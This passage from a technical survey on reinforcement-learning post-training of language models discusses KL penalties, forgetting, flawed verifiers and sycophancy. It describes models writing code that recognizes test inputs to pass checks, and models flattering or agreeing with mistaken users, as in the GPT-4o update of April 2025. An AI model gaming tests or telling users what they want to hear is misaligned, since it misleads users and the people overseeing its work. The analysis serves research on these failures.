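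The KL penalty also requires keeping a frozen copy of the model in memory as a reference. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that copy takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds that the reference model must process every generated answer in full, which can take a lot of compute at scale even though the model never needs updating.

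DAPO's model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's earlier model of the same size, and it needed half as many training steps. A system can therefore succeed without the KL penalty, but we can't tell whether removing it helped, because the team reported no separate test of that change. They started from ordinary GRPO, which scored 30%, and added five other changes one at a time.

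The team also found that in early runs with PPO and GRPO, the answers to some questions became nearly identical. They attributed this to a rule that an update could raise a token's probability by at most 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012, while the limit had no effect on a token already at 0.9. Raising the limit to 28% kept the answers more varied.

### Keeping or resetting the reference model

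Use of the KL penalty still varied in 2025 and 2026. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) lists Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO as successful reasoning systems without a KL penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, includes the penalty in its objective but reports a weight of 0.0.

Other developers kept the KL penalty. Wang, Gao and Ke (2025), in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, include it to limit drift and stabilize training on small datasets. The DeepSeek team took a middle position in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model. They found that different subjects benefited from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

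DeepSeek also corrected how it estimated the penalty. For each token, GRPO usually computes

ρ/π − ln(ρ/π) − 1,

using the probabilities that the reference model and the policy give the token. If the tokens come from the current policy, this averages to KL(π, ρ), as intended. But if training treats the sampled tokens as fixed and simply differentiates the expression, the resulting update reduces KL(ρ, π) instead. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some GRPO training may have used this other direction by accident. Some reports that the penalty was unhelpful may therefore concern a different penalty from the one their authors described.

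A weak penalty is not reliable protection either. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes an attempt to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts in 20 characters, with length as the only reward and β set to 0.001. The model soon filled its whole length limit with random numbers. All eight answers in each group then got the same reward, so GRPO had no reward differences to train on and the model stopped improving. Although the title uses the term reward hacking, this was a collapse in training rather than an exploit, because the outputs scored far worse than a short summary would have.

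The KL penalty can also stabilize training when the reference model isn't pretrained. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, without the penalty, GRPO's error rate rose during training when rewards came only at the end of a task. Those models started from scratch, and the penalty compared each policy with the recent version that had generated the samples. The result supports limiting the size of each update, but provides little evidence about staying close to a pretrained model.

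Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this while training models to give shorter answers. If such a policy changes too quickly, it can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. A moving reference prevents such rapid changes but, like the step-by-step penalty of Rawlik and colleagues, does not limit the policy's total drift.

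Training to the optimum multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by e<sup>r/β</sup>, then rescales. If the trained policy becomes the new reference, the next round multiplies by the same factor again, so k rounds have the same optimum as a single round with a penalty of β/k. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.01, and with enough rounds the original model's influence almost disappears.

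In the RLHF experiments of *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), resetting the reference worked better than keeping the original one and lowering β to match. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable. This suggests that a later policy is sometimes a more useful reference than the pretrained model, but only if there is reason to trust the later policy.

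### Forgetting without a penalty

Staying close to the original model also helps preserve its other abilities, but Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that training without the KL penalty caused less forgetting than this might suggest. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, either by imitating example answers or with GRPO, using a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept much more of their performance on unrelated tests than the models trained by imitation.

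The amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the original and trained models, even though the researchers measured the divergence only on the new task. They studied this in more detail with a small image classifier that learned to recognize clothing and then to tell even digits from odd ones. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so many different policies could solve the task perfectly. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot about clothing, and 71% of the variation in forgetting for the language models.

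Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to sampling. Each update uses answers that the model already gives with reasonable probability, whereas example answers from elsewhere can pull the model in an arbitrary direction. To test this, they worked out which correct labels for the digits would require the least divergence and trained the classifier to imitate those. The classifier forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Low divergence therefore seems to matter more than the training method, at least in this simple case.

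In a simplified setting, they also proved that reinforcement learning ends at the closest policy that solves the task, even without a penalty. For pass-or-fail rewards, that policy would be Dymetman's filtered reference model. Real training often doesn't reach it. Dymetman cites several studies in which trained models were right more often than the original model on the first attempt but solved fewer problems when both had many attempts. This is probably partly because common correct answers appear in more samples, so training reinforces them more often than rare ones.

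Other work gives mixed evidence on forgetting. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) say that models forget less when trained on verifiable rewards than when trained by imitation. In four models trained with GRPO from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base, 70% to 77% of the weights hardly changed, compared with 12% and 60% in two models trained by imitation. But small changes in weights can have large effects on behaviour, as the film-review experiments showed. *The Choice of Divergence* describes forgetting as a frequent side effect of training on verifiable rewards. Both claims can be true, because a model can forget less than it would under imitation and still lose abilities that the original model had.

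Shenfeld's results are also relevant to OpenAI's InstructGPT, which got worse at tasks such as translation despite a KL penalty. The presence of a penalty is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will forget. The divergence the model reaches is more informative, and a developer can measure it without including a penalty in the training objective.

### Passing the check without doing the task

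The DAPO team chose to check final answers because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking. A checker removes one source of error, but it tests only part of what people want. Comparing an answer with a key doesn't test the reasoning, and Wang and colleagues warn that models can reach a correct answer through steps that look plausible but are wrong or redundant. Tests of a program cover only some of its possible inputs, so code can pass by recognizing those inputs and returning the expected results.

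Even simple answer keys take some work to make reliable. The DAPO team had a language model rewrite its mathematics problems so that every answer was an integer, because the checking program could misread answers in other formats. This reduces the number of correct answers marked wrong, but the program still accepts an integer that is correct by luck.

The KL penalty cannot make up for a faulty checker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that the penalty "bounds how much the policy changes, not the direction of that change". It also notes that two answers with the same reward from a checker may not be equally correct.

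An invented programming problem shows how this can favour cheating. Suppose the reference model solves the problem properly once in a million attempts, and once in 1,000 attempts writes code that only recognizes the test inputs. Both kinds of program pass and earn a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the best policy passes about 96% of the time, and about 999 of every 1,000 passing programs are cheats. If cheating were impossible, the best policy would pass only about 2% of the time, as in the earlier example of a difficult problem. The penalty suppresses the honest solution much more than the cheat because the reference model produces the honest solution less often.

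Lowering β would make both kinds of program more likely without changing the ratio between them, since their rewards are equal. Only a better checker, such as one with hidden tests or a review of the code, would give the honest program a higher reward.

Cheating is most likely on problems that a model can rarely solve. If the reference model in the example solved the problem properly in one attempt out of ten, only about 1% of the best policy's passing programs would be cheats. A flaw in the tests therefore does the most damage when developers use hard problems to teach new skills.

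Researchers cannot tell how much the KL penalty matters by comparing how often finished models cheat, because those models also differ in their training problems, checkers and safeguards. To isolate the penalty's effect, they would have to train the same model on the same flawed tests with and without it, then compare how often the two versions cheat at equal pass rates.

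## Positivity, flattery and loss of variety in chat models

Comparing finished chat models is a poor way to find out whether reward training gave them the faults seen in the early sentiment experiments. A chatbot may sound cheerful because its reward favoured cheerful answers, or because it copied the tone of example answers. To separate these causes, researchers have to compare one model at several stages of training, or change only the reward.

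### Glowing book reviews

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compared book reviews by language models with reviews by people. The researchers chose 742 books from Goodreads, with ten human reviews of each, and had every model write up to ten reviews per book. A classifier trained on film reviews then labelled each review as positive (1) or negative (0), and they averaged the labels for each book. The table shows the share of books with an average above 0.95.

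| Reviewer | Training after pretraining | Books with an average above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 2.8% |
| Llama-2 | none | 5.9% |
| Vicuna | supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat | RLHF | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | several stages | 100% |

Because each book has at most ten reviews, an average above 0.95 means every review was positive. This strict standard makes the differences look larger than they are. If each of a model's reviews had the same chance of being positive, 5.9% would correspond to about 75% positive reviews, and 82.1% to about 98%.

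The three open models share the same pretrained base, which wrote reviews almost as mixed as those by people, so the positivity must come from later training. Wu and colleagues concluded that RLHF reduced variety the most, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because Meta first trained Llama-2-chat on example answers. Vicuna learned from conversations between users and ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so it may have copied positivity that ChatGPT learned through RLHF.

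Wu and colleagues suggested that people prefer positive text and that RLHF passes this preference on. They did not test any reward models, for instance by comparing the scores they give to favourable and unfavourable reviews of the same book, so the link to the reward remains a conjecture. One explanation from 2019 doesn't apply, because nobody had trained these models against the classifier that judged them. Training therefore did not reward them for exploiting its errors, as it had rewarded the gibberish policy.

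The positivity was also hard to remove. Asking Llama-2-chat to write as a particular person lowered its positivity figure from 82.1% to 58.1%, but GPT-4's fell only to 97.6%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made the text more random, and at the loosest sampling setting only about half of Llama-2-chat's reviews were still coherent. The same kind of narrowing is useful for programming problems, where the models' solutions were similar to one another but more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human solution.

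### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with users or flattering them when an honest answer would not. Unlike the positivity of a glowing book review, it depends on what the reader thinks. The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A sentiment classifier would have missed much of this, since a reply that shares a user's anger isn't positive.

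OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

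The tests before release mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. Three days after the release began, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it started restoring the previous version.

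The user trial was unlikely to reveal the fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up votes will do well on both the reward and the trial, much as a film-review policy scores well on the classifier used to train it. The expert testers, who used a different standard, did notice something.

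In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In 2019, Jaques and colleagues rewarded chatbots for similar feedback, and those chatbots also drew warmer reactions without getting better quality ratings. That study had few votes, whereas ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI. More votes give a more precise measure of what people click on, but what people click on can still differ from what helps them.

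Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, called any use of thumbs-up data risky in a comment reprinted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. OpenAI more cautiously described its own explanation as an early assessment, and it did not publish a comparison with a model trained without that data. The data therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but this has not been proven.

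### When the reward favours agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes a model agree more often with a mistaken user. They started from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Let p be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with the user. Let m<sub>1</sub> be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, and m<sub>0</sub> the average over the others. Under the best policy, the share of agreeing answers becomes

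p m<sub>1</sub> / ( p m<sub>1</sub> + (1 − p) m<sub>0</sub> ),

so agreement increases exactly when m<sub>1</sub> is larger than m<sub>0</sub>.

Suppose the reference model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and each agreeing answer earns 0.1 more reward than each correction. The best policy then agrees about 40% of the time at β = 0.1 and about 97% at β = 0.02. If the reference model never agrees with a mistaken user, neither does the best policy. When rewards vary, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can also make m<sub>1</sub> larger, even if corrections score better on average.

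The researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. In each prompt, the user suggested a wrong answer or objected to a correct one. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-n sampling. Choosing from more candidates made the selected answer more likely to agree on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely to agree on the others. Best-of-n sampling doesn't retrain the model, so the reward must have caused both changes. Optimizing the same reward can therefore make a model more honest on most prompts and more sycophantic on the rest.

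A reward model could learn this bias from people, but the evidence that people generally prefer agreement is weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly the answers in three sets of human comparisons validated the user. In Anthropic's data, people preferred the more validating answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers from competing models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

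Much of this preference was for answers that agreed with correct claims, which isn't sycophancy. But for mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The size of the bias therefore depends heavily on who chooses and how.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is largest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. Votes in ChatGPT come from the people who wrote the prompts.

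Developers increasingly use language models instead of people as judges, and the instructions for these judges can introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model using GRPO and a language-model judge. For each of 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, one run rewarded the value and another rewarded its opposite. The instructions for "social harmony", for example, rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Another language model wrote that rule when asked only for criteria for social harmony.

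After 1,000 training steps, the models rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those rewarded for the opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and had grown from 0.3 points at step 10. The paired runs differed only in their grading instructions, so this is direct evidence that the reward had an effect. It doesn't show how common the effect is, because the researchers picked the values because they made a judge favour sycophantic answers. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

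### Sycophancy without a reward for it

Other sycophantic behaviour starts before any preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models from five families. When the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even models that had only been pretrained shifted towards B, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Much of this was simple suggestion. A sentence that only mentioned B as one of the options had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

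The models behaved differently when a user objected after they had answered. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than its pretrained base, even when both had been equally certain. Preference training wasn't always responsible. In the Tülu 3 family, the tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning and DPO reduced it, while in the OLMo 2 family it grew at every stage.

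Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a less obvious cause of sycophancy in a newer model, OLMo 3. The model gave up correct answers under pressure 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO, although its training data contained no clear examples of this behaviour. The preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred in 10.6% of cases.

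The researchers traced the increase to the models that had written the answers. In about half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to users. Write C for the model behind the preferred answers and R for the one behind the rejected answers. The reward that best explains such choices is

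r(y) = ln( p<sub>C</sub>(y) / p<sub>R</sub>(y) ),

where p<sub>C</sub>(y) and p<sub>R</sub>(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to answer y. DPO therefore moves the policy towards whatever distinguishes the large model from the small one, including its readiness to give in.

Training on this half of the data alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. Supervised training on the preferred answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. The choice of data therefore caused the sycophancy, even though people never rewarded flattery. The preference objective made the data's effect much stronger.

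Sycophancy can increase without any change to the model. In another experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody other than the user made little difference. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse, although the users in the experiment were invented.

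### Weddings, agreement and goblins

The reward model behind the wedding parties apparently favoured the same subject for every story. A reward for agreement favours different answers for different users, because the answer that pleases one user contradicts another. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward can favour agreement on both sides of the same dispute. A sycophantic model may therefore seem varied, and even balanced, to someone reading its answers to many different people. The sycophancy is visible only when users with different beliefs ask the same question and their answers are compared.

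A reward model trained on real requests is also unlikely to favour the same subject in every answer, because text about weddings, for example, would not answer a question about tax. A small stylistic habit can still spread because it fits into answers on nearly any subject.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI had unknowingly given these metaphors especially high rewards while training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. A feedback loop in training also spread the habit to other modes, until OpenAI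 withdrew the personality and removed the reward for creature metaphors.

The goblins became a problem only through repetition, like the smiles in the 2019 sentiment continuations. The developer identified the reward responsible for the goblins, unlike in the case of the book reviews.

### The wrong explanation for text-davinci-002

Many researchers blame RLHF for a broader loss of variety, known as mode collapse. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes this loss as a side effect of preference learning that makes outputs "start to sound the same". Some of the early evidence for blaming RLHF came from a model that OpenAI had not trained with it.

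The model was text-davinci-002, the main subject of *Mysteries of mode collapse*, whose title originally ended with "due to RLHF". When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. Janus wrongly suspected reinforcement learning, and nobody corrected the assumption for months. The suspicion was reasonable, because pretraining rewards a model for spreading its probability over every plausible continuation, whereas maximizing a reward concentrates it.

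OpenAI had in fact used supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that labelers had scored 7 out of 7. Janus added a correction but maintained that RLHF also causes collapse, citing the wedding parties and the "pls halp" summaries from 2020.

The correction matters less than it might seem, because training on only the top-rated outputs still makes highly rated text more likely, even without a reward model or a KL penalty. Some of those outputs may also have come from models trained with RLHF, in which case text-davinci-002 could have copied their tendencies.

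A later post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared text-davinci-002 with its pretrained base and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. When asked for a random number, the RLHF model did not collapse to 97. On other random-number prompts, no model consistently had the lowest entropy. The post suggested that the KL penalty may preserve variety in RLHF, because keeping the model close to the original limits how far its entropy can change.

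Readers raised several objections. The post had first used the wrong model as the pretrained base, and correcting this removed its clearest example of a base model with less variety than the RLHF one. One commenter reported that text-davinci-003 wrote only greeting-card verse, while text-davinci-002 could easily vary its topics and forms. The commenter also argued that next-token entropy was the wrong measure, because a model can vary its wording and still end at the same wedding party.

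A calculation supports that argument. Suppose a model has 500 equally likely endings for a story, and training makes it always choose the same one without changing the variety of its wording. The entropy of the whole story falls by ln 500, or about 6.2 nats. Over 250 tokens, that is only 0.025 nats per token, which would be almost impossible to see on a chart. The KL penalty doesn't rule out this kind of fixation, as the wedding example showed.

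The post's author agreed that the phenomenon was hard to measure. A note added after the release of GPT-4's technical report acknowledged that RLHF had made that model's probabilities less well calibrated. The remaining, narrower claim was that there was no strong reason to expect RLHF to cause more collapse than other fine-tuning.

### Separating the stages of training

Testing that claim requires models whose training is fully public. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. Each version answered every prompt 16 times, in 15 tasks ranging from mathematics to story writing. The researchers measured how much the 16 answers differed in meaning. The table shows how each training stage changed this variety, as a percentage of the pretrained model's.

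| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of variety in both full versions. Think lost more at that stage than Instruct, and its examples came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. This left much more variety in Instruct for DPO to remove. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu that found variety largely intact after supervised fine-tuning, followed by a collapse at the DPO stage. Different training examples could explain the disagreement.

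These results show that reinforcement learning caused little of the loss of variety in OLMo 3, but the same may not be true of RLHF, because OLMo 3's reinforcement learning stage used verifiable rewards without a KL penalty, and AI models rather than human labelers produced its DPO comparisons. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, which found that RLHF reduced variety more than supervised fine-tuning did.

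A loss of variety also isn't always harmful. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers on one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing wrong answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained. In story writing, a language-model judge preferred the fully trained models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, but the stories had become much more alike. RL-Zero's stories kept nearly all their variety, and the judge preferred them in only about half of their comparisons.

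The story results also support the objection to next-token entropy. Think's stories used a wider range of word sequences than the pretrained model's (0.80 compared with 0.23) but varied less in meaning (0.20 compared with 0.54).

Human preferences could cause such narrowing through what researchers call typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists it among the proposed causes of mode collapse. Suppose the bias adds α ln ρ(y) to the reward, where ρ is the reference model and α is the strength of the bias. The best policy's probabilities, before rescaling, are then proportional to

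ρ(y)<sup>1 + α/β</sup>,

if the answers are otherwise equally good. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.02, the exponent is 6, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 64 times as likely. In this case, the reward and the reference model both favour the same common answers, and the KL penalty slows the narrowing without reversing it.

The less common answers remain possible, though. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems by 16 models. The models relied heavily on a few stock words, openings and rhymes, but their rarer poems were still remarkably varied. This pattern fits the formula for the best policy, but supervised training on a narrow set of examples could also produce it, so we can't tell from the poems alone whether a reward was responsible.
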